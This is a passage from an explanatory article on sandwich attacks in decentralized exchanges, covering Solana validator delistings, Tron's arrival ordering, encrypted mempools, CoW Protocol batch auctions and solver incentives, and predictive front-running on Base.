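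Staking programs then began excluding validators that seemed to be helping attackers. A validator gets more turns if people stake more SOL with it, and the large staking programs direct much of that SOL. The Solana Foundation removed some validators from its program in June 2024. Marinade, a staking pool, blocklisted others in February 2025, and Jito's pool dropped more in October 2025.

| Period | Attacks per day | Three consecutive transactions | Spread over several blocks | In blocks from over-represented validators |
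|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jito mempool open (from July 2023) | 9,000 | 54% | 39% | 50% |
| After it closed (March 2024) | 28,000 | 87% | 13% | 7% |
| After the Foundation's removals (June 2024) | 46,000 | 84% | 15% | 16% |
| After Marinade's blocklist (February 2025) | 26,000 | 18% | 79% | 9% |
| After Jito's removals (October 2025) | 20,000 | 1% | 96% | 2% |

The last column covers validators whose blocks contained more than 1.5 times as many attacks as expected from their share of blocks. The first period's daily average is low because its early months had hardly any attacks.

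Closing the mempool brought attacks down from their peak, but they rose again, so the bots must have had another way to learn about orders. The delistings seem to have changed attackers' methods more than they reduced attacks. By late 2025, a bot typically bought in one block and sold in a later one, often produced by a different validator. Such attacks are riskier, but 88% of all Solana attacks in the study made money before fees.

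It's hard to say how much the delistings contributed to the lower counts in 2025. The counts aren't adjusted for trading volume, and attacks were already becoming less concentrated among particular validators around the start of that year.

Validators may also still be leaking orders. *Quants are paying $4,000 a month to front-run Solana trades* (Wise, 2026) reports on an investigation by Andrei Vacariu of Corvus Labs, who says validators sell early access to the trades they receive, starting at 10 SOL (about $1,000) a month. Buyers can try to place trades in any validator's block, so the seller's own blocks needn't contain an unusual number of attacks. The subscriptions also wouldn't show up as transaction fees, so if they are common, attackers kept less than the $345 million in the table.

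### Why the "don't front-run" flag failed

Victims became more concentrated among users of a few trading apps as attacks became less concentrated among validators. One app, Axiom, accounted for 41.4% of victims in the second quarter of 2025 and stayed above 37% after that. Its share of victims was 14 to 21 times its share of trades.

Axiom's high ratio doesn't show that it leaked its users' orders. Apps like Axiom handle many trades in obscure tokens with small pools, where sandwich attacks are more profitable. Some victims were probably bystanders. When Heimbach and colleagues counted only attacks with a single victim, Axiom's typical ratio fell from 18.9 to 8.1, which is still high enough to need an explanation.

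Nearly all of these victims had asked for protection. Since April 2025, apps have been able to add a flag called "jitodontfront" to an order, and 98.5% of Axiom's 21.5 million victim transactions from then on carried it. The flag applies only to bundles sent through Jito's auction. Jito accepts a bundle containing a flagged order only if that order comes first.

This stops a searcher from submitting a front-run, the trader's order and a back-run as one bundle. But the searcher can leave the trader's order out of the bundle and send the front-run to the validator separately. The flag then has no effect, even if the front-run lands directly ahead of the trader's order. It also has no effect on a purchase in an earlier block, and most attacks now start with one. Only 16.5% of the attacks on flagged Axiom orders included the tip that searchers pay to use Jito's auction, which suggests that most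 attackers bypassed the auction.

We can't tell from the 98.5% figure whether the flag reduces attacks. Apps set it for their users, usually on nearly every order or on none, so Axiom has few unflagged orders for comparison. The flag may well block some attacks, but it doesn't give users the protection its name suggests.

Axiom also has a "Secure" setting, which sends orders only to approved validators. A trader who uses it still has to trust the app and every validator on the list. Heimbach and colleagues don't report separate results for this setting.

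### Arrival order on Tron

On Tron, anyone can read pending orders, but block producers are supposed to include them in order of arrival. A searcher therefore can't buy an earlier place by offering a higher fee. In 2024, Tron's founder, Justin Sun, claimed that this blocks about 98% of front-running and that the remaining bots mostly fail.

Processing transactions in order of arrival still rewards speed. Anyone can ask a computer on the Tron network for its list of pending transactions, so a bot can query many of these computers and spot an order soon after the trader sends it. The bot then sends its own purchase to the block producer by a faster route, and the purchase sometimes arrives before the trader's order.

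Heimbach and colleagues think this is the most plausible explanation for the Tron attacks, though they can't confirm it. Attacks were spread fairly evenly across block producers, so it is unlikely that a few producers were breaking the rule. The typical attack had 13 transactions between the front-run and the victim, as one might expect from a race that the bot can't control precisely.

They say their data don't support Sun's claim, because the bots completed tens of thousands of attacks with success rates of 74% to 96%. But these rates don't test the 98% figure, because they leave out the races the bots lost. A bot that loses the race buys after the trader, so the result isn't a sandwich and the study doesn't count it.

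The study also found that sandwiches made up at least 60% of all trades for eleven of the twelve bots. These bots could have been losing 98% of the time only if lost races usually didn't end in a trade, for example because their purchases were set to cancel if they arrived too late.

Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Equal Opportunity*, argue that arrival-order rules in general have this weakness. These rules can guarantee that an order goes ahead of another if every honest computer clearly received it first. When two orders arrive close together, the sender with the better connection tends to win. In their example, a European and an Australian trader simultaneously try to claim a $200,000 profit. If the European's request comes first 75% of the time, the European's chance is worth $150,000 and the Australian's is worth $50,000, solely because of where they are.

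One proposal adds a random amount to each order's recorded arrival time. Orders sent almost together then have nearly equal chances of going first, while an order sent much earlier still keeps its place. In tests, the random amount was up to five times the longest expected network delay. With a delay of 400 milliseconds, the figure the paper gives for a planned version of Solana, that would be up to two seconds. The system handled as many transactions as before, but each took 12% to 42% longer.

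Random ordering makes sandwich attacks less profitable but may not stop them. In one example, an attacker makes $800 if the three trades land in the right order, loses $400 if the attacker's two trades are swapped, and breaks even otherwise. If all six orders are equally likely, the attacker makes an average of about $67 before fees, which could make the attack worth trying on a network with very low fees.

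### Private sequencers on Base and Arbitrum

Base and Arbitrum are rollups, layer 2 networks that record their results on Ethereum. Each has a single sequencer that receives orders privately and decides their sequence. The sequencer's operator can read all the orders, but other people normally can't.

Base's protection failed briefly in August 2023, when some services that connect users to the network exposed pending transactions. One bot made 202 sandwich attacks over 16 days, a period that matches the known leak. In each of the 199 attacks completed within a single block, its back-run copied the victim's fee settings exactly. The victims used 128 different combinations of settings, so the bot had almost certainly seen their orders. Developers fixed the software, and these attacks stopped. Later attacks on Base mostly hit people whose repeated trades were easy to predict.

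Arbitrum's design is similar, so the difference between 1,889 attacks and none may be due to luck or to attackers' lack of interest. The absence of recorded attacks on Monad is even weaker evidence of safety, because Monad had been running for only seven months when the study ended. Solana had been running for more than three years before the first attack in the data.

*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, January 2026) found no sustained or economically meaningful sandwiching on five Ethereum rollups with private mempools, including Base and Arbitrum. The study left out Solana and Tron, so it does not necessarily contradict these results.

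Between January and September 2025, 54,527 sets of trades looked like sandwiches, nearly all of them on Base. About 95% failed basic checks for a real sandwich. For example, the attacker's two trades should be about the same size, but on Base they were within 10% of each other in only 14% of cases. Sandwich-shaped trades were also a very small share of most flagged bots' activity, so the pattern was probably a coincidence.

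The two studies agree closely about Base. Heimbach and colleagues found only one group of attacks there in those nine months, and all 239 spanned more than one block. Gogol and colleagues looked only within single blocks, so they would have missed these attacks.

Their conclusion that such attacks lose money is less convincing, because they estimated profits with a formula and didn't trace what each bot received. For the earlier 10,000 USDC order, with a front-run of 5,063 USDC and no fees, their basic formula gives a profit of about 25 USDC, while the three trades actually yield 101 USDC. The version they applied to real trades adds a factor that makes the profit almost vanish, so the result is little more than the assumed pool fees of 0.05% on each of the bot's two trades. On Base, the median front-run was $2,230 and the median "loss" was $2.23, or 0.1%, which equals the two fees combined.

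Private sequencers seem to have worked well, probably because searchers can't see the orders. Gogol and colleagues warn that attacks could return if rollups adopt public mempools or order-flow auctions. According to Heimbach and colleagues, such auctions already operate on Base and Arbitrum, and some may give searchers full signed orders.

### Ordering rules that anyone can check

An arrival-order rule is hard to enforce because a finished block doesn't prove when its producer first saw each order. A verifiable ordering rule avoids this by using only the trades in the block and the pool's starting balances. One example is CLVR, the proposed rule mentioned earlier in connection with splitting trades:

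1. The block producer collects the trades for a pool.
2. The producer puts first whichever trade would leave the price closest to where it started, then repeats this choice with the trades that remain.
3. Other computers redo the calculation and can reject a block that doesn't follow the rule.

Suppose a searcher that already owns enough ETH tries to sandwich the 10,000 USDC order by submitting a purchase for 5,063 USDC and a sale of 2.5187 ETH. The sale moves the price least, so it goes first. The searcher's purchase goes next because it brings the price back almost to its starting point, and the trader's order goes last. The trader gets 4.9500 ETH, almost the full quote of 4.9505, and the searcher roughly breaks even.

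Anyone can read the order under this rule, but the searcher gains less from reading it because it can't choose the sequence. The rule covers only one block. If the searcher submits only its purchase, CLVR puts it ahead of the trader's larger purchase, and the trader again gets just 4.9010 ETH. The searcher can then try to sell in the next block, as bots on Solana often do.

Verifying the sequence also doesn't show whether the producer left out an order or added its own. Unichain, a rollup from the company behind Uniswap, uses secure hardware to build its blocks, so traders have to trust the hardware as well as the ordering rule.

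### How an encrypted mempool works

An encrypted mempool hides an order's contents until the network has fixed its place. Garimidi, Bonneau and Heimbach, in *On the limits of encrypted mempools*, describe the usual steps:

1. The trader's wallet encrypts the order and broadcasts it.
2. Validators put it in a block without being able to read it.
3. Once the block is final, the network decrypts the order.
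4. The network executes the orders in the sequence it has already fixed.

Most designs make sure that decryption doesn't depend on the sender. If traders held the keys to their own trades, a searcher could send many encrypted trades, wait to see where they land, and reveal only the ones in profitable positions.

| Who can decrypt | When the contents become readable | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
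| A committee, usually of validators | When enough members, such as two-thirds, release their shares of the key | Members can secretly combine their shares early |
| Secure hardware | When the program inside reaches the agreed point | Users must trust the hardware |
| Anyone who solves a time-lock puzzle | After a long calculation that can't be split among many computers | The timing is imprecise, and somebody has to run fast hardware |

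Committees are the most common choice for holding the decryption keys. Garimidi and colleagues caution against assuming that validators who can be trusted to agree on blocks can also be trusted with the keys. Everyone can see if validators try to rewrite the blockchain, but a committee that reads orders early leaves no public evidence. Alhaddad and Kavousi (2026) add in *DecryptChain* that once enough of the committee has turned malicious, honest participants have no easy way to recover within the protocol. They propose a design based on proof of work, the system Ethereum used when it still had miners.

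An order can also become public without being executed. In zkSecurity's example, a block producer places an encrypted order near the end of a block, after transactions that use up the block's capacity. The network decrypts the order but can't execute it, so searchers can read it while the trader still wants the trade. zkSecurity recommends that validators release their decryption shares only once a block is final, and that the network always execute whatever it decrypts.

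Even in a well-run system, encryption doesn't automatically hide a message's size, when the trader sent it or the internet address it came from. The sender's account and fee settings usually stay visible too, because the network has to check that someone can pay. A trade on a particular exchange may also need a recognizable amount of computation. These clues can sometimes be enough for a searcher to gamble on an order without being certain what it is.

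Padding every message to the same size or adding delays would hide some of this but make the network slower or more expensive. Hiding the fees is harder, because people could then flood the network with encrypted transactions they can't pay for, unless each one came with a cryptographic proof that it was funded.

The wallet or app also usually sees the order before encrypting it, so if Solana's apps are leaking orders, an encrypted mempool wouldn't stop them.

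The extra delay also gives prices more time to move, so more honest traders' orders will fail their slippage limits. Searchers also can't back-run an order they can't read. *Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens* (Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) argues that ordering transactions blindly suppresses the auctions that return money to users. Passerat-Palmbach works at Flashbots, which runs one of these auctions, but the objection follows from how such auctions work. The loss matters less for ordinary traders, whose rebates are often zero.

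### Deployments and plans in late 2026

The most important recent deployment is encrypted transactions on the main network of the Aptos blockchain, announced on October 12, 2026. Aptos validators decrypt these transactions together in batches. *TrX* (Fernando, Policharla and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly from Aptos Labs, describes how to build this kind of encryption into a fast blockchain.

According to *Aptos Introduces Built-in MEV Protection with Encrypted Mempools*, a post written before the launch, the developers expected no loss of performance. But encrypted transactions cost users more. Radar Digital's *Aptos activates Encrypted Mempool on mainnet* reports that the minimum gas price doubles for an encrypted transaction, and that each one carries a fixed charge of 375 gas units. Gas measures the computation that the network charges for.

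The encryption is also optional. Most people will probably use it only if their wallet turns it on for them, given how many Uniswap traders kept their default slippage setting. Aptos' *Encrypted Pending Transactions* warns developers that other people may still see the sender, gas settings, expiry time and signatures. It's too early to know whether the feature has reduced sandwich attacks.

Gnosis Chain, a smaller network closely related to Ethereum, has offered committee-based encryption through a system called Shutter since 2024. Ethereum has no date for an encrypted mempool. The leading proposal, LUCID, depends on another change, FOCIL, which would let validators require a block to include certain transactions. Developers have scheduled FOCIL for a future upgrade called Hegota but haven't scheduled LUCID, so encryption probably won't arrive before the upgrade after Hegota.

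## Batch auctions and solver competition

A batch auction collects orders for a short interval and settles them together, usually at one price. This is meant to make the sequence of orders irrelevant, whereas ordering rules and encrypted mempools control who goes first. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed batch auctions for stock exchanges in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), with an auction as often as every tenth of a second.

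Most exchanges process messages one at a time. Suppose a trader is offering to sell a share for $100.00 when public news raises its value to $100.10. The trader tries to cancel the offer while several fast firms try to accept it. They all saw the news at the same moment, but only the first message to arrive counts, so the trader loses 10 cents if any of the firms is faster. People who post offers therefore charge everyone a little more to cover such losses, and firms keep buying faster equipment.

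A batch auction treats all messages from the same interval equally, so a tiny lead no longer matters. If the trader still fails to cancel in time, the firms have to compete on price instead of speed, and their bids push the price up to about $100.10.

Ethereum already groups trades into blocks, as a batch auction would, but it executes the trades in each block one after another.

### Two buyers, a seller and an attacker

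Suppose three people send orders to a batch auction. One buyer wants 5 ETH at up to 2,040 USDC each, another wants 3 ETH at up to 2,010, and a seller offers 8 ETH for at least 1,980 each. Any price between 1,980 and 2,010 lets all three trade in full. If the auction picks the middle of that range, everyone trades at 1,995.

An attacker who has seen these orders adds an order to buy 4 ETH and another to sell 4 ETH. Both go through at 1,995 USDC, so the attacker pays 7,980 USDC, receives 7,980 USDC and loses the fees. Even if the attacker pushed the price up to 2,010, both amounts would be 8,040. A sandwich needs two different prices, as in the earlier fee-free example, where the searcher bought ETH at an average of about 2,010 USDC and sold it at about 2,050.

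### How CoW Protocol fills an order

The best-known batch auction for crypto traders is CoW Protocol, which people mostly use through the CoW Swap website. Professionals called solvers compete to fill the orders. The 10,000 USDC order goes through these steps, mostly as CoW DAO's *CoW Protocol Documentation* describes them:

1. The trader gets a quote and signs an order. With a quote of 4.9358 ETH and a 1% tolerance, the order has a minimum of 4.8864 ETH. It isn't a blockchain transaction, so it never enters the mempool.
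2. A central service collects the open orders into an auction. It starts a new auction when orders change or a new block arrives, among other times, and gives solvers 15 seconds to respond, according to the software company MetaLamp.
3. Solvers look for the best way to fill the orders. They can use public pools, their own tokens or another user's order in the opposite direction. Each solver bids the amounts it promises to deliver.
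4. The service scores each bid by its surplus, meaning how much more than the minimum the traders would receive, plus any fees for the protocol. It picks the combination of bids with the highest total score.
5. A winning solver sends the transaction to the blockchain. It has three blocks to do so on Ethereum, according to CoW DAO. A program there checks the trader's signature and the 4.8864 ETH minimum before releasing the trader's USDC.
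6. CoW DAO pays or charges the solvers each week.

Like an ordinary pool, the blockchain program guarantees only the minimum. If the winning solver promised 4.9600 ETH, the 0.0736 ETH above the minimum depends on CoW DAO's rules and accounting. CoW DAO's *Solver rewards* explains that when a settlement produces less than expected, the solver can cover the gap from a shared reserve but has to repay it later. So if a bot sandwiches the solver's trade in a public pool, the solver normally bears the loss and has a good reason to prevent the attack.

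CoW's documentation also says its pricing rule makes the order of trades irrelevant. But CoW DAO's *What is solving?* requires equal prices only for trades in the same direction. Two people buying ETH with USDC in the same auction must pay the same price, but someone selling ETH may get a different one. The two-buyer example relied on a single price for both directions, so it doesn't fully describe CoW. An attacker still can't easily profit from buying and selling in one auction, because a solver has no reason to pay more for ETH than it charges.

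### Sharing the gains from a batch

Suppose someone is selling 5 ETH in the same auction as the 10,000 USDC purchase. If the two orders went separately to the example pool with its 0.3% fee, the buyer would get 4.9358 ETH and the seller 9,871.58 USDC. A solver could instead match the orders directly at 2,000 USDC per ETH, leaving each trader about 128 USDC better off.

A solver might also give nearly all of that gain to one side. Canidio and Henneke (2024) point out that the auctioneer can't observe what each trader would have received alone, so it can't tell how to divide the gain. CoW addresses this by using the solvers' bids on individual orders as a benchmark. CoW DAO's *Fair Combinatorial Batch Auction* describes a filter that rejects any joint bid that gives a trader less than an available individual bid would.

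If a solver has offered the buyer 4.9358 ETH in a bid on that order alone, a joint bid that gives the buyer 4.93 ETH fails, however well the seller does. A joint bid that gives the buyer 4.94 ETH passes, even though the seller gets most of the gain. The filter also depends on solvers making serious bids on individual orders, because weak bids set a low minimum for joint bids.

CoW previously relied more on checking trades afterward against the prices in a list of public pools. The forum post *Towards formalizing EBBO rules* acknowledged that some settlements had failed this fair-price test. Another post, *Combinatorial Auctions*, called the test a large operational burden and a source of centralization. CoW DAO's *Solver competition rules* still lists other offenses that software can't easily prevent, such as using fake tokens to inflate a score or shifting surplus from one trader to another.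 CoW DAO monitors every settlement and can take part of a solver's deposit for repeated violations.

Traders therefore have to trust CoW DAO for any price above the minimum. Pod Network's *CowSwap Solver Auctions* describes the central auction service as a single point of failure. Pod has an interest in saying so because it is developing a replacement.

### Rewards and penalties for solvers

CoW's reward resembles a second-price auction, in which the winner's payment depends on the runner-up's bid. Suppose the best solver can deliver 4.9600 ETH and its closest rival 4.9550. If both promise all they can, the trader gets 4.9600 ETH and the protocol pays the winner the difference, 0.0050 ETH (about $10). If the winner promised less, it would keep the ETH it didn't deliver, but its reward would fall by the same amount, so it has no reason to do so.

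However, CoW caps the reward on Ethereum at half the protocol's fee from the trade. One quote in its documentation has a 0.02% fee, which would be $2 on this order and would cap the reward at $1. The winner would then do better by promising 4.9555 ETH. It would still win and earn the $1, and it would keep 0.0045 ETH, worth about $9, that would otherwise go to the trader. To do this, it has to guess its rival's bid, and it risks losing the order if it guesses wrong. CoW distributes the unused reward money partly according to the quality of solvers' bids, which gives them some further reason to bid high.

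However, the cap limits how much two solvers can gain by agreeing that one of them will bid low. Without it, the winner's reward would grow as its rival's bid fell.

A trader can't fully rely on the price promised in the auction, because the penalty for winning an order and not filling it is small. On Ethereum it is at most 0.01% of the order's value for most pairs of tokens, and never more than $20. For the 10,000 USDC order it is $1. If ETH rises by 0.1% after the auction, a solver that has to buy the ETH elsewhere pays about $10 more than it expected and would rather pay the penalty. The order then goes into another auction at the new price. If ETH falls instead, the solver fills the order and keeps the difference. Failures also reduce the solver's weekly rewards, and CoW DAO says it chose the penalties so that solvers would usually fill the orders they win.

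### Dutch auctions and batch-only pools

UniswapX, a service from the company behind Uniswap, auctions orders individually. *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* (Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes these as Dutch auctions, in which the demanded price becomes less favorable to the trader until a solver accepts it. The trader's demand might start at 5.00 ETH and fall by 0.01 ETH at a time, down to a minimum of 4.90. If the winning solver doesn't deliver, it pays a penalty and the trade goes to an ordinary pool. In a later version, solvers first submit quotes, and the one with the best firm quote gets to fill the order.

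A solver that could deliver 4.97 ETH makes no profit by accepting at 4.97, so it waits for the required amount to fall, at the risk that another solver accepts first. The more rivals it has, the less time it can safely wait. Suppose the improvement each solver could offer over the public price is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. In Chitra and colleagues' formula, a solver with one rival then offers half of the improvement it could, while a solver with nine rivals offers 90%. On average, the trader gets a third of the maximum improvement with two solvers and 82% with ten.

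UniswapX can protect a trader from sandwich attacks without batching orders, because the solver must deliver the agreed amount whatever happens in the pools. Batching orders and delegating execution to a solver are therefore separate protections, and CoW uses both.

A pool can also batch trades itself, so that traders don't need solvers. Canidio and Fritsch propose a pool that trades with everyone in a batch at one price and uses a different formula from Uniswap's. Chan, Wu and Shi (2025), in *Mechanism Design for Automated Market Makers*, agree that this design prevents risk-free profit within a batch, but object that it doesn't fully specify which orders to fill when too many are eligible.

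### Prices compared with ordinary swaps

Avoiding a sandwich attack doesn't guarantee a good price. To measure the price alone, researchers have to compare a solver's trade with an ordinary swap that nobody attacked. Yuminaga, Chen and Sui (2025) made this comparison for CoW Swap, UniswapX and 1inch Fusion in *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*. They used trades from August 2023 to February 2024 between ETH and two other tokens, USDC and a joke currency called PEPE.

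For each trade, they simulated the same swap in the pair's largest Uniswap v2 pool and largest v3 pool, using the balances at the start of the block. They subtracted the network fee from the simulated result and calculated how much more or less the solver had delivered.

All three services did better than the v2 pool for USDC and ETH, by 1% or more on trades above 100 ETH. But a sensible trader wouldn't have used that pool, because the v3 pool usually gave better prices. Compared with v3, the typical gain was close to zero or slightly negative, and only CoW Swap consistently did better.

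| Service | Smaller USDC–ETH trades, compared with v3 | Larger USDC–ETH trades, compared with v3 |
|---|---|---|
| CoW Swap | Results varied widely | Usually more than 0.20% better, sometimes nearly 1.5% |
| 1inch Fusion | Worse below 1 ETH | About 0.05% to 0.10% better |
| UniswapX | About equal or worse below 5 ETH | Up to about 0.10% better |

For PEPE, the v2 pool was the sensible alternative because it held about $10 million, while the v3 pool shrank from $5 million to $2 million. CoW Swap beat the v3 pool by more than 5% on trades below 1 ETH, but this mostly shows that the v3 pool was poor. The typical gain over v2 was small and increased with trade size on CoW Swap and UniswapX.

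The 10,000 USDC order is worth about 5 ETH, so these results suggest that a solver would have made little difference to its price. A 200 ETH swap would have had a better chance of a real gain, probably because splitting a trade among several sources helps more when the whole trade would noticeably move the price in one pool.

Direct matches between users explain little of the improvement. Yuminaga and colleagues cite a master's thesis by Vigan Lladrovci that found negligibly few such matches on CoW Swap. More than 85% of CoW Swap's trades used public pools, while more than 85% of UniswapX's volume came from professional market makers trading their own tokens.

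The comparison has several weaknesses, and they don't all point the same way:

- Each simulated swap used a single pool. Ordinary trading apps can also split orders between pools, so the solvers' real advantage was probably smaller.
- The data include only completed trades. A solver might have left the difficult orders unfilled.
- CoW and 1inch were giving solvers about 16 million COW and 10 million 1INCH tokens a year, which helped pay for better prices. CoW has changed its rewards since then.
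- The simulated swaps happened in the same block as the solver's trade. Any cost of waiting for the auction is missing.

Yuminaga and colleagues also leave out sandwich attacks on the simulated swaps, which helps separate price improvement from protection against those attacks. The earlier estimate of losses on public orders was about $74 per $100,000, or 0.074%. For a small trade that would otherwise go through the public mempool, avoiding that loss is probably worth more than the price improvement. But a trader can avoid most of the loss by sending an ordinary swap through a private channel, so the case for using solvers is strongest for large trades.

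### Why there are so few solvers

From August 2023 to February 2025, two solvers handled more than 90% of UniswapX's volume, and three handled about 80% of 1inch Fusion's. CoW Swap was less concentrated, with about 25% going to its largest solver, the trading firm Wintermute, and roughly 10% to each of the next five. CoW Swap also had the best results in the price comparison. This fits the idea that competition helps traders, although CoW Swap's solvers also used different sources of tokens and received different subsidies.

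More than 2,000 addresses had filled orders on UniswapX by early 2024, but only 12 did so that January. Uniswap controlled who could take part, which explains some of the concentration. Chitra and colleagues show that a market could become concentrated even with open entry, because solvers must pay for software and infrastructure before they know whether they will win.

In their model, each extra rival reduces both a solver's chance of winning and its profit when it wins. Suppose again that the improvements solvers can offer are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A solver with one rival expects to earn 1/6 per auction, while a solver with nine rivals expects only 1/110. Solvers stay out if entering costs more than they expect to earn. The number who enter then grows only as fast as the cube root of the number who could, so with 1,000 times as many potential solvers, about 10 times as many would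 enter.

However, adding solvers doesn't always help traders. Solvers looking for a rarely traded token may interfere with one another, and each has less reason to search hard if it probably won't win. Chitra and colleagues find that limiting entry in such cases can give the trader a better price, even though the remaining solvers keep more for themselves. Crowding should be a small problem for common pairs such as USDC and ETH, so the finding isn't a strong argument for restricting entry there.

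A small group of solvers could also collude. If the two main solvers both offered the trader just over 4.8864 ETH, the trader would see the order filled within the chosen limit. The same firms compete in repeated auctions, so each could punish a rival that started bidding higher. The market-share figures don't show that this has happened, and a solver outside the group could break up the arrangement by offering more. CoW's fair-price rule also limits collusion by requiring solvers to at least match the public pools on its list.

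### Trades outside the batch

An attacker can get around the one-price rule by trading outside the auction. For example, a searcher who learns of the 10,000 USDC order while the auction is running could buy ETH in the example pool before the order settles. If a solver then fills the order from that pool, the searcher can complete the sandwich by selling the ETH afterward.

The attack is riskier than an ordinary sandwich because another solver may fill the order from a different pool or from its own tokens. The searcher then has to sell without the price rise it expected. But every solver can read the open orders, so the attack doesn't require access to the public mempool. The claim in CoW's documentation that bots can't extract the slippage tolerance is too strong. Such attacks do appear to be rare, since the 2026 comparison of routers described earlier found almost no sandwiched orders from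 CoW Swap.

An attacker could also buy in one batch, wait for other people's orders to raise the price in the next, and sell in a third. Longer intervals between batches would make this riskier, because prices can change and competitors can step in, but they would also make honest traders wait longer.

### When a plain order does as well as a clever one

Batching also doesn't stop people from gaining by misstating what they want. In the example with two buyers, the seller was willing to accept 1,980 USDC per ETH, and the auction chose the midpoint of 1,995. If the seller can read the buyers' limits and falsely demands 2,009, the midpoint rises to 2,009.50, and the seller receives 116 USDC more for the 8 ETH than with an honest order, which is easier to write.

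A market is strategy-proof if no trader can gain by misstating their wishes, whatever everyone else does. Chan and colleagues stress that a single price for each batch doesn't guarantee this. For example, if there are more eligible orders than can be filled and the auction favors those with the best stated prices, a trader can exaggerate their price to get picked.

They propose a pool that works as follows:

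1. It takes its price at the start of the block, say 2,000 USDC, and ignores any order that wouldn't trade at that price.
2. It matches buyers with sellers at 2,000 until one side runs out. Its own balances don't change.
3. It fills the remaining orders from its own tokens in order of arrival. It stops filling each order when the order is complete or the price reaches the trader's limit.

Suppose two buyers each spend 10,000 USDC and one seller offers 5 ETH. The first buyer gets the 5 ETH at 2,000 USDC per ETH. The second buys from the pool and gets 4.9505 ETH, ignoring fees. The two buyers pay different prices, but a sandwich within the block still fails. When buyers are in the majority, every seller gets exactly 2,000 and every buyer pays at least that, so nobody can buy and resell at a profit.

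A buyer's limit determines when they stop buying, but not the price of the ETH they buy before then. A buyer who overstates the limit may pay more for ETH than they think it is worth, and one who understates it may miss a worthwhile purchase. Fake orders don't help either. If the second buyer added a sale of 5 ETH to create more trades at 2,000, they would buy and sell 5 ETH at the same price, and the two trades would cancel out.

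The proof requires a network that records when orders arrive, so that nobody can backdate an order or block someone else's. On a network like Ethereum, where one party controls each block, Chan and colleagues prove only that nobody can make a risk-free profit within a batch. They also assume that the pool can fill part of an order, and study a single two-token pool in isolation.

These assumptions allow an attack across two blocks. Suppose one person is selling 5 ETH and another is buying with 10,000 USDC. Without interference, the buyer would get all 5 ETH. A faster trader anticipates the purchase and buys the seller's ETH first for 10,000 USDC. The slower buyer then has to use the pool, gets 4.9505 ETH and pushes up the price. If nobody else trades first in the next block, the faster trader can sell the 5 ETH to the pool for 10,099 USDC. The faster trader's gain and the buyer's loss are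 about the same as in the original sandwich. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only one block, but it shows that faster traders can still profit from their speed in a strategy-proof market.

School choice shows more clearly how rules can protect people who don't know how to act strategically. Until 2005, Boston filled each school first with children who had listed it as their first choice. Officials considered second choices only if places remained, so a child who listed a popular school first and didn't get in could also lose a place at their second choice. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) study what happens when some families understand this and others list schools in the order they like them.

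Suppose three children all prefer school A, then B, then C, and each school has one place. Ana has priority at A, and Ben has priority over Carla at B. Ben's family honestly lists A first. Carla's family knows she is unlikely to get into A, so they list B first. Ana gets A, and Carla gets B because nobody else listed it first. Ben gets C because B is already full when officials consider his second choice.

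Under the system that Boston adopted instead, schools assign places provisionally and reassign them if a child with higher priority applies later. Ben applies to B after A turns him down, and his priority gets him the place even if Carla listed B first. Families can't improve their child's assignment by misstating their preferences, so Ben's parents don't need to know what other families are doing.

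Pathak and Sönmez prove that honest families in effect lose their priority to strategic ones under the old system. Strategic families do at least as well in the old system's best equilibrium for families as they do under the new system, so they have a reason to oppose the change. Neither system helps parents who misjudge which school would suit their child, just as a strategy-proof market can't help a buyer who overestimates what ETH is worth.

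## Attacks on predictable behaviour

Hiding an order or controlling its place in a block doesn't help if someone can work out the order before the trader sends it. The clearest example is on Base, where a private sequencer normally keeps pending orders secret.

### A purchase every two minutes

In early 2025, three wallets on Base were spending similar amounts of ETH on newly created tokens about every two minutes, and did so more than 230 times. A bot began buying each token a few seconds before them and selling it a few seconds after. Heimbach and colleagues list three consecutive rounds, shown here with the last three digits of each block number. Base adds a block every two seconds.

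| Token | Bot buys | Wallet buys | Bot sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANNON | Block 580, for 0.000688 ETH | Block 581, for 0.0758 ETH | Block 583, for 0.000726 ETH |
| GROK3 AI | Block 644, for 0.000726 ETH | Block 646, for 0.0703 ETH | Block 647, for 0.000763 ETH |
| DEEPSEEK | Block 700, for 0.000763 ETH | Block 702, for 0.0985 ETH | Block 703, for 0.000819 ETH |

The bot never placed a whole attack within one block, which suggests that it couldn't see the orders and was predicting them. Besides timing, it could use the public steps that came before the purchases in each round. One account sent ETH to a new address, and that address created a token and set up its pool.

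Nearly all the token creators and buyers got their money from accounts that trace back to a single source, so one automated operation was probably launching tokens and buying them itself. Heimbach and colleagues found no link between that operation and the bot.

The bot made $206 from 239 attacks, before about $8 in network fees. Its success rate was 51%, the lowest of the 23 bots the study lists individually on Ethereum, Tron and Base. The bot that could read orders during Base's 2023 leak succeeded 99% of the time and made about $9 per attack, compared with 86 cents for this bot.

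The 51% probably refers to attacks that made money after fees, because only about 53 of all 1,889 attacks on Base lost money before fees. It doesn't measure how often the bot predicted correctly, because the study, as on Tron, leaves out attempts that caught no victim, such as rounds in which the expected order never came.

A bot that buys ahead of predicted orders can profit even if most of its predictions are wrong. If the expected order doesn't arrive and nobody else trades, the bot can sell at about the price it paid. With a 0.3% pool fee, it loses about 0.6% of its stake, compared with a gain of 5% to 7% when the order does arrive. Before network fees, it breaks even if about one prediction in ten is right. The bigger danger is that a token's creator empties the pool while the bot is holding the token, which could cost the bot its whole stake.

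The profit was small partly because the stakes were small. All three rounds in the table are consistent with a constant-product pool holding about 2.5 ETH. If the wallet had accepted a price about 7% worse in the first round, a stake of 0.1 ETH would have earned about 0.005 ETH, more than 100 times what the bot made.

Gogol and colleagues are more pessimistic about blind attacks. They estimate a 5% to 20% chance that the attacker's trades land in the same batch as the victim's and in the right order. Under their formula, the smallest order worth attacking is then roughly $1,500 to $3,000, which is 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as if success were certain. The wallets on Base were spending only about $200 at a time, but the bot avoided the main difficulty by using separate blocks, and the pools were much smaller than those in the model.

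### When the attack comes before the quote

A slippage limit caps the loss in an ordinary sandwich attack because the trader gets a quote before the attack starts. A bot that predicts the order can buy before the wallet requests a quote, so the wallet sets the limit relative to a price the bot has already raised.

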